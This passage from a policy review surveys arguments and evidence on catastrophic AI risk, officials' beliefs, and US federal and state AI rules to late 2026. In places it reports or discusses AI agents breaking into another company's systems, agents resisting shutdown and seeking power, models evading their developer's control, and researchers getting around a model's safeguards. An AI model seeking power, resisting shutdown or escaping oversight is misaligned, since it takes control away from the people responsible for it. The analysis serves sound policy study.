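Omaar acknowledged to senators that policymakers can't know which experts are right about the risk, and proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would look for signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities like a person's. The institute would agree on a definition, devise tests and decide in advance whom to notify. Agreeing on a definition could take some time, as *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers dispute the meaning of both "general"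 and "intelligence". Detecting AGI would also be useful only if there were still time to act.

The innovation-first groups do not oppose safety as such. Eight days after the researcher Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, ITIF's sister organisation, the Center for Data Innovation, published *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), whose title is a fair summary of their position. But some safety measures do slow progress. For example, a developer that must pass an outside test before release will sometimes release later.

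### Whose values existential-risk research reflects

Some of the sharpest criticism of existential-risk research comes from people who have worked in the field. Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) from two of its main centres, at Oxford and Cambridge. They call the study of catastrophe "vital" but think its most influential approach combines three unusual beliefs: that humans should become something better through technology, that the best future contains the largest total of happiness, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

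The approach leads to conclusions that few people would accept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk partly as a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By that definition, a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly without much new technology is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

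Cremer and Kemp have only indirect evidence of what most people believe. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. In another, 760 members of a transhumanist association replied, and 90 percent of them were men. Neither survey covered the general public's views on the far future, and Cremer and Kemp say that much more such research is needed.

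They also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which helped support years of mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war left the president alone able to order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. He presented it as a response to a hypothetical technology, but his paper appeared in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could find it useful.

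Cremer and Kemp propose a more democratic approach, in which researchers separate estimates of how likely a catastrophe is from opinions about which future is best, and panels of ordinary citizens judge proposals to reduce the risk. This could easily lead to stricter rules than longtermists propose, which would do little to reassure Thierer. Cremer and Kemp ask why the field so rarely considers stopping a dangerous technology, and they think the public is often more cautious than its government.

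The criticism does not apply to every argument for prevention. Someone can want to prevent a disaster because it would kill people alive today, and the cost-benefit case needs no more unusual premise than that. They still need a reason to believe the disaster could happen.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

One of the main reasons people give for thinking that AI threatens humanity is that capable AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the best-known defences of this claim don't establish enough. They would need to show that many AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about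 other people and the law.

The usual evidence is that training often produces goals nobody intended. Engineers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end instead. An agent that learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad accepts these examples but notes that they involve simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

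That last evidence is weak. GPT-4o is an old model, and how a system responds in a conversation may not predict how it acts on its own. In July 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The episode doesn't show that the agents were seeking power, but companies now release systems that do much more than answer questions.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that they took to suggest that most agents would resist being switched off. In a simple example of this kind, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. If we assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in every possible order, shutdown has the highest value in only two of the six orders. If staying on offered nine outcomes, shutdown would come first in only a tenth of the orders. The result they proved is much more general.

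Thorstad replies that training does not assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. Turner's method of counting would then imply that most agents enter Dreamland and never leave. Either engineers can remove the danger this easily, or counting outcomes is of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Even an agent that avoids shutdown does not necessarily want to rule the world.

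This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it does not show that AI is safe. It also does not address misuse by people. According to Anthropic, for example, criminals and state-backed groups have tried to use its models to design bombs and pathogens.

Thorstad thinks governments should have an argument as strong as their level of concern. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, counters that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. By that standard, officials can justify concern without proof that AI will seek power, as long as they have no convincing reason to think it won't. How much they should spend on such an uncertain danger is a separate question.

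### Institutions and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change nearly everything but reject much of the debate about superintelligence. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can shape rather than something like a separate species. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

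Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. In their view, many AI executives ignore this, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to protect society. Others, they argue, understand the obstacles but want to keep existing institutions as they are, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

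Kapoor and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. They agree with sceptics that AI may speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. They then ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers and changing how regulators work.

They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think making each model safe or keeping it away from the wrong people is enough. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent, so its managers don't have to predict who will attack.

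*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) similarly proposes judging a country by its vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, partly because tests of a model alone poorly predict what will happen once people use it. In a survey reported in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), the vast majority of experts who responded wanted a coordinated effort to build resilience. However, agreeing was easy because respondents did not have to pay for that effort.

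The claim about pace depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously. They note that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is wise because such results go out of date quickly.

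Slow institutions may also delay the benefits of AI more than the harms. A company with a new drug has to wait for regulatory approval, but someone making a weapon does not. The weapon maker still faces difficult laboratory work, but that obstacle does not come from institutions. This imbalance makes resilience more urgent and is a reason not to take much comfort from how slowly hospitals adopt new software.

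### Where the policies differ

| | What should come first | Limits on developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Rights assessments and accountability for present systems | Citizens should decide which systems get built |
| Thierer | Freedom to innovate, informal standards, international dialogue | Against bans and pauses |
| Omaar | An institute to detect AGI | Against halting research over speculative fears |
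| Kapoor and colleagues | Resilience and institutional reform | Slowing down can buy time but should not become the goal |
| Cremer and Kemp | Democratic judgement of which risks to take | Bans and moratoriums should be real options |

They agree on more than the table shows. None of them thinks the long-term risk is zero. Thierer would accept precaution for some uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, which is the kind of present harm that worries AlgorithmWatch.

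Some measures would also satisfy people on both sides of the distraction argument. An outside tester could check whether a model discriminates and whether it helps users make weapons, and a duty to report serious incidents would cover both kinds of harm. The pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would make a country more resilient to ordinary epidemics. But teaching courts to recognise biased algorithms does nothing to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, and resilience is little help in a disaster that nobody can recover from.

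The hardest disagreement is about time. AlgorithmWatch wants policy to rest on evidence, and Thierer wants people to learn by trial and error, but conclusive evidence of the worst dangers might come only with the disaster. Resilience also takes years to build. Kapoor and colleagues can accept rapid progress in AI because they expect society to have time to adapt. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within two years could see the same slow pace of institutions as the best reason to stop AI development.

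## What policymakers believe about catastrophic risk

Most people in these disputes are trying to change officials' minds, which is worth doing only if officials' beliefs affect what governments do. The simplest explanation for inaction on catastrophic risk is that officials don't believe the warnings. If so, better evidence or a more credible messenger should lead to policy. If officials already accept the warnings and still do little, something else must be stopping them, such as elections, rivalry or lack of time.

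There is much less evidence about officials' beliefs than about the public's, and most of it comes from small groups that researchers reached through their own contacts.

### Interviews with people who work on policy

Nathan and Hyams, of the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people who work on policy for AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of new technology, how well existing institutions deal with them and what gets in the way. They ran from late 2019 through 2020, so some took place before covid-19 and some during it. The researchers grouped recurring ideas from the transcripts under four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

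"Scepticism" here means doubt that governments could handle a catastrophe, not doubt that one could happen. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An author of AI policy wasn't sure what the response would be to a big international crisis involving AI. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 arrived, a senior epidemiologist feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, much as the United States had changed its thinking about terrorism after September 11, 2001.

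Several interviewees moved quickly from possible threats to things they could do soon. For example, when asked about future dangers, someone who worked on British research policy described lessons from the covid-19 response. Nathan and Hyams call this a "problem-solving mindset". The habit is sensible in a civil servant, but it may also help explain why distant dangers get little attention even from people who accept that they are real, since there is often no obvious next step to discuss.

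Under "realism", interviewees described many of the pressures that theories of short-termism predict. The epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding because emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions. An intergovernmental civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to their member states, the daily news and rival agencies, and have little incentive to consider risk. The UN health official said that governments will put their own citizens first in a crisis, however many agreements they have signed.

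But they disagreed that incentives determine everything. A former government researcher thought lawmakers mainly lacked time, and compared them to "single parents with three jobs". If that is right, good staff could solve much of the problem by doing the work for them, though staff can't do much for a politician who would lose votes by acting.

The "influence" theme is about what one person can achieve. In the most striking story, an interviewee who works to influence legislators persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of the problem deserved more attention. The aide changed a small piece of language in a directive, which meant that a significant amount of money would go to relevant research on ethics. According to the interviewee, the member didn't really care about these issues or understand them. The change reached the fourth level of the uptake scale, a dedicated budget,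 even though the politician responsible seems to have had no relevant belief. This is only one anecdote, and the interviewee takes some of the credit for the result.

The intergovernmental civil servant thought individuals have the most influence while a subject is new, because they can rarely change anything once political positions have hardened. Positions on AI were still open in Washington in 2019, but they are much less open now that opposition to AI rules has become a normal Republican position.

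Several interviewees were most hopeful about governance outside government, including through codes of conduct, technical standards, research funders, insurers and pension funds. The head of one non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for working on safety policy, because profit and tenure mostly come from other work. The director of another pointed out that businesses may leave a country that regulates alone.

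### Obstacles and opportunities at three levels

Nathan and Hyams sorted what they heard into three levels, which they call micro, meso and macro:

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (micro) | No new ones | Individual action, help for non-governmental organisations |
| Institutional (meso) | Short-term incentives, policy language, reform momentum, neglect of the topic | Policy language, reform momentum, (institutional reforms) |
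| Societal (macro) | Economic competition, strategic competition | None listed |

Policy language and reform momentum appear in both columns because they can help or hinder. A health ministry that asks the treasury to fund "preparedness" will face pointed questions about what the word means and what return the spending will bring, and the word has no standard definition. An official who supplied a good one might get the money. Momentum tends to keep a policy alive once it has staff and funding, but it doesn't protect a subject that has neither. The UN health official gave this momentum as a reason that the International Health Regulations exist, although purely short-sighted states would never have agreed to them.

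Nathan and Hyams list no opportunities in the societal row of their table because they reason that any change would have to start with a person or an institution. The gap doesn't mean the interviewees thought competition between states was impossible to restrain.

The table supports a distinction between two kinds of neglect. Some neglect is close to accidental, because overstretched officials have no familiar term for a danger and no deadline for dealing with it. An energetic individual can often fix that. Neglect that comes from military or economic competition, or from elections, is harder to fix because powerful people benefit from the status quo.

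"Institutional reforms" is in brackets because the interviewees did not bring up new institutions for the future, such as commissioners for future generations, although academics often propose them. This may be because they had seen too many reorganisations. The UN health official said that turf battles defeat any new system, "no matter what lovely system you want to create". This is a reasonable objection, and the short lives of the Israeli and Hungarian commissioner posts give it some support. Officials may also tend to overlook reforms to their own institutions, a possibility Nathan and Hyams suggest for further research. But the interviewees' silence is weak evidence either way, because someone who favours a commissioner for future generations might not think to mention it in an hour's conversation about pandemics.

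### The dispute over the phrase "global catastrophic risk"

Interviewees disagreed about whether to use the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One said that it "scares" senior leaders and sounds "too far out" to officials who manage risks, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to the terms they already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in three to five years someone could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

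In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American security practitioners how likely AI was to cause human extinction. A retired three-star general co-wrote the foreword.

Nathan and Hyams think both interviewees may be right, for different audiences. Familiar terms probably work better inside government. The more alarming phrase may help to raise public concern, which they think is needed before governments will confront competition between states. This last suggestion is doubtful, since messages about extinction have done badly in tests on American voters.

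The dispute is some evidence that disbelief was an obstacle around 2020, at least among senior leaders, but it is second-hand because it comes from people describing their bosses. The interviews also do not show how common any view was. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then asked for further introductions, and they do not claim that the group is representative. Officials who think talk of global catastrophe is silly were probably less likely to agree to an hour-long interview about it.

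### Researchers in AI and biotechnology

If much of the hope for reducing catastrophic risk lies outside government, it matters whether scientists are willing to take on that work. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field. Four fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. The study again relied on contacts and introductions to find participants, though Nathan and Hyams also looked for people to fill gaps in the group. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, paid for it.

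The policy interviewees mostly described obstacles to acting, while many of the scientists were less interested in policy. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred never to think about it. A computer scientist said colleagues know someone will have to build institutions to control AI but think it is "somebody else's job". Nathan and Hyams call this the "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that displaces curiosity about rules.

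Yet many interviewees discussed rules in detail, from screening DNA orders to changing what journals publish, and presented themselves as exceptions in an indifferent profession. Nathan and Hyams suggest that the study may have attracted unusual scientists, or that scientists care more about policy than they admit to one another. If the second explanation is right, much of the profession's silence comes from scientists misjudging what their colleagues think.

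The researchers also often worried about fields other than their own. One who had watched safety norms develop around DNA synthesis was "amazed" that scientists designing new proteins had nothing similar. As a result, the people who could still change a technology at an early stage pay little attention to its dangers, while those who worry about it work in neighbouring fields and have little influence. The study calls this "Collingridge misalignment", after David Collingridge, who argued that by the time people have developed a technology it can be too late to reform it.

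Some of the scientists' inaction did come from disbelief in the risks. A senior AI researcher said only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously, though this was before ChatGPT and before the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction risk from AI. A biotechnology interviewee thought biologists had concluded from Asilomar that there had been nothing to worry about, since recombinant DNA turned out to be quite safe. The precautions taken at Asilomar, when the risk was still uncertain, may therefore have made the next generation of biologists less cautious.

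In the two sets of interviews, each group expected the other to act first. Officials placed much of their hope in researchers, companies and funders, but a leading biologist said the field was not desperate to govern itself; the problem was "that we can't get anyone else to govern us". Either group could therefore believe every warning and still do nothing.

### Local American officials before and after ChatGPT

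*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) has the best sample of elected politicians. A survey organisation questioned random samples of officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

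| Share of officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the United States until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the United States until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 25 points among Republicans and nine among Democrats, although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. These are large changes for a single year, and they suggest that politicians' opinions about new technology are not fixed by party.

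An official can view AI's effects to 2100 negatively without expecting catastrophe. One who expects lost jobs and constant surveillance would give the same answer as one who expects extinction, and the first worry was probably more common. When Hatz and colleagues asked about particular effects between 2025 and 2050, 83 percent of officials expected more surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. The question closest to catastrophe was about war between great powers, which 56 percent thought AI would make more likely. The survey had no questions about extinction or losing control of AI.

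The survey also included a small experiment on long-term thinking. Before asking about 2100, the researchers reminded a random half of the officials that some children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder made no detectable difference to the answers. Perhaps a two-sentence reminder was too short to change anyone's mind. The experiment also measured only what officials predicted, not how much they cared, so it can't show whether thinking about children would make them spend more on prevention.

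Officials' support for regulation in general rose clearly between 2022 and 2023, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in support for any specific policy. Over both years, 72 percent of officials favoured rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 80 percent favoured stricter data privacy rules.

The officials also had little reason to work out the details of the regulation they supported. Fifty-seven percent thought their own government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel well enough informed to make them.

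The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection. The samples are random, which makes them better than those in the interview studies, but officials who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. The two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. The results don't necessarily apply to members of Congress or state legislators, let alone politicians abroad. They may also be out of date, because much has happened in AI since 2023.

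### Security practitioners in 2026

In the more recent 2026 survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about catastrophe directly. They conducted it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The funder published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, so it has an interest in evidence that officials are worried.

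The think tank invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15 for $150 each. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries and assistant secretaries, intelligence officials and retired generals.

Few of the policymakers surveyed regarded advanced AI as science fiction. Their median guess was that AI with human-level ability in all domains would arrive in 2032. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put it at 10 percent or more. Estimates of this probability varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

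Most of these officials did not equate losing control of AI with disaster. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, a toll that covid-19 may have exceeded. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. "Outside human control" could describe an agent that briefly escapes from a test as well as a permanent loss of power over the world, so the 33 percent figure is a poor measure of how many officials fear a global catastrophe.

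The next survey question was how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents would accept a risk of less than 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept at least 20 percent. Twenty-four percent were too uncertain to give a limit.

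Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of the risk with the highest risk that person found acceptable, and report that 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. However, only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. By the published percentages, 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range and 22 put the risk lower. Someone who put both in the same range might think the risk is 2 percent and be willing to accept 4 percent. It is therefore safer to conclude that a little under half of those who answered both questions think AI is more dangerous than it should be. The foreword refers to "a majority of respondents", but the 34 people in the first two groups are less than a third of the 111 respondents.

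Even so, it is remarkable that 25 people with this background think their country runs too great a risk of mass death. Respondents were nevertheless divided on how to develop AI, with 38 percent of all respondents preferring a balance between speed and safety, 32 percent leaning towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Their most common worry was that adversaries would misuse AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Seventy-two percent ranked this among the top three threats to national security, while only 39 percent ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI systems that high.

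Opinions on biology were similar. Of those who answered an optional section on biological and chemical weapons, about two thirds thought AI was already making biological weapons a greater threat or would within a few years. They accepted that AI can help design pathogens but disagreed about how much this matters, since an attacker must still grow, store and spread the organism.

Many respondents complained in writing that their profession did not understand how fast AI was changing. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one wrote. This resembles the scientists who each felt like an exception. If most of a profession calls it complacent, at least some of them must be wrong about their colleagues. Others pointed out that the government has no procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision, so an official who saw one would not know what should happen next. A vocal minority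 rejected superintelligence as a guide to policy and suspected companies of using the idea to attract investment.

These practitioners were worried before the events that got Congress's attention. The survey closed six days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and almost two months before Jacob Coxon's warning. But the think tank recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals, and acknowledges that the group probably includes too many people who consider AI important. All of them were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible.

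### What belief can and can't explain

Disbelief may still explain a good deal of inaction, because these studies provide little evidence about the people with the most power to block a law. A few well-placed doubters are enough to stop a bill, and concern among town councillors and former assistant secretaries need not affect what reaches the floor of Congress. President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and a senior House Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

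Inaction on pandemics is harder to explain by doubt about the risk. After 2020 no official could seriously doubt that a pandemic might kill millions, but the White House later closed its pandemic preparedness office and cut its biosecurity team. Nathan and Hyams make a similar point about climate change, where decision-makers have long accepted the science but have not acted decisively.

Officials can also agree about the size of a danger and disagree about what to do. Suppose two officials both think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if the United States develops advanced AI first. One thinks the chance would be 15 percent if China got there first and that the two countries will never agree to slow down, so this official wants to go faster to reduce the danger. The other thinks an agreement is possible and would cut the risk to 3 percent, and so wants to negotiate. Both would give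 the same answer in a survey that covered only the risk of catastrophe. This may partly explain why the security practitioners were so worried about AI but still disagreed about how fast to develop it.

The congressional aide's story suggests that the reverse can also happen, and that a politician with no opinion about catastrophe can end up funding efforts to prevent one. A proper test would follow the same officials for several years and compare their beliefs with their votes and funding decisions, which none of these studies did. The local officials survey comes closest, but it can show only that far more officials wanted the government to regulate AI in 2023 than in 2022, with no more agreement on what the rules should be.

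## Whether United States policy takes up long-term AI risk

Over the past four years, under two presidents, the federal government has studied the danger that AI could escape human control and has told the Pentagon to plan for much more capable systems. But as of December 2026, no federal rule requires AI companies to guard against losing control of the systems they build. States have written such rules, and the White House has spent much of the past year trying to override them.

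### An assessment of extinction risk every ten years

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act, is the oldest of these measures and has the longest time horizon. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Act's definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction, not a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The first report was due within a year and later ones every ten years, according to the reference site PolicyRisk (2026). The Act also required a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

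Legislators seem to have had misuse in mind when they included AI. *Senate Report 117-254*, a committee's explanation of the bill, lists AI as a technology that people might abuse. The Act became law about three weeks after ChatGPT was released.

Homeland Security gave the work to RAND, a research organisation, which published its assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months late. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) summarises the assessment, which covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. On AI, they looked well beyond misuse, considering how it might contribute to a nuclear war, a pandemic or the breakdown of economies and governments, and whether it might disempower humanity.

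This is level 3 on the uptake scale because a law requires someone to keep revisiting the subject. The requirement is very light, though. The next report isn't due until about 2033, and half of the security practitioners who answered the 2026 survey expect human-level AI by 2032. No later federal AI measure appears to build on the assessment, and its release a few days before a presidential election probably didn't help.

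### The 2023 order, the Action Plan and the defence act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and how those models did in safety tests. The main threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The order's definition of dangerous models included those that could help people make biological weapons and those that could evade human control through deception. So the United States was at level 4 on loss of control for almost fifteen months.

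The reporting duty was weak, since a company had to report its test results but could still release a model that had done badly. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, fairly calls the order "light-touch" because it relied heavily on voluntary commitments. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which also ended the reporting duty.

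The government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about building data centres, exporting American AI and removing regulation, but it acknowledges that developers poorly understand how their most capable systems work. It recommends research on ways of controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main reason is that the armed forces can't depend on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. This concern about control is more like concern about a faulty missile than concern about extinction. Because a plan cannot appropriate money, this counts as a mention, level 1.

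The defence act for fiscal year 2026 did more. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators from the two chambers put a version of it into the compromise defence bill that December, renaming the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The bill became law on December 18, 2025.

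Section 1535 of the act required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Its members are senior defence officials, who must meet every quarter. According to Lawfare, their tasks include forecasting how AI will develop, assessing what adversaries are doing, and writing policies to reduce the risks of advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence. This is another level 3 measure, but it is more serious than the ten-yearly report because the officials who do the forecasting also run the department that would use the systems. The committee must both adopt advanced AI and guard against it, and Section 1535 doesn't specify which takes priority. The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a database of AI laws. That report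 should show how the committee has divided its time between the two jobs.

### Executive action on frontier AI in 2026

In May 2026 the White House was ready to sign an order that would have invited companies to let the government examine their frontier models, the most capable at any given time, before release. Trump cancelled the May 21 signing ceremony, which executives had planned to attend, and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. By September, Musk was among the technology leaders asking for more government oversight.

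Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony on June 2. The order keeps a voluntary period of early government access, but only for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and it forbids interpreting this as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). It also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) links the order to the weaknesses that models like Anthropic's Mythos had revealed, and notes that the order doesn't compel companies to share anything about their latest models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", meaning one that a person or a foreign state could use.

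Later that month the Commerce Department did restrict two of Anthropic's leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through export controls. It acted in response to Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and suspended the models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls before the end of June.

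This episode counts against the view that the government won't burden its own leading firms, though less than it first seems to, because the controls were meant to stop foreigners, lasted a few weeks at most, and took both models away from Americans only as a side effect. It does show that officials can stop a frontier model quickly when they have an existing law to use. The export laws gave them power over who could use the model, but no comparable federal law would have let them stop a model for resisting its developer.

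CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it. Without the text, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the framework has much substance or how closely companies are following it.

After the alarm in Congress that month, Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Reuters. On September 29 he signed an order telling federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" and giving his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Technology companies signed a separate accord the same day, which Trump praised as "morally binding" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*,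 citing Deadline). A moral obligation carries no penalty, so the accord is not a binding rule. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the June order and argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". That phrase seems to describe federal policy at the end of 2026 reasonably well.

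### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
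- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally. A company could lose control of such a model before anyone outside has heard of it. Developers of any frontier model must publish a report when they release one. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

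SB 53 lets the company decide how much risk is too much. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois legislators have since passed their own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes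 Federal*.

These laws reach level 4 on loss of control, which no federal measure has done since January 2025. But the disasters they describe are small by the standards of people who study catastrophe. The lowest threshold in common use for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, 200,000 times California's threshold. A company could comply by thinking carefully about an accident that kills a few hundred people, without considering anything worse. In practice, the same precautions would probably help against worse disasters too, at least until a system became capable enough to defeat them.

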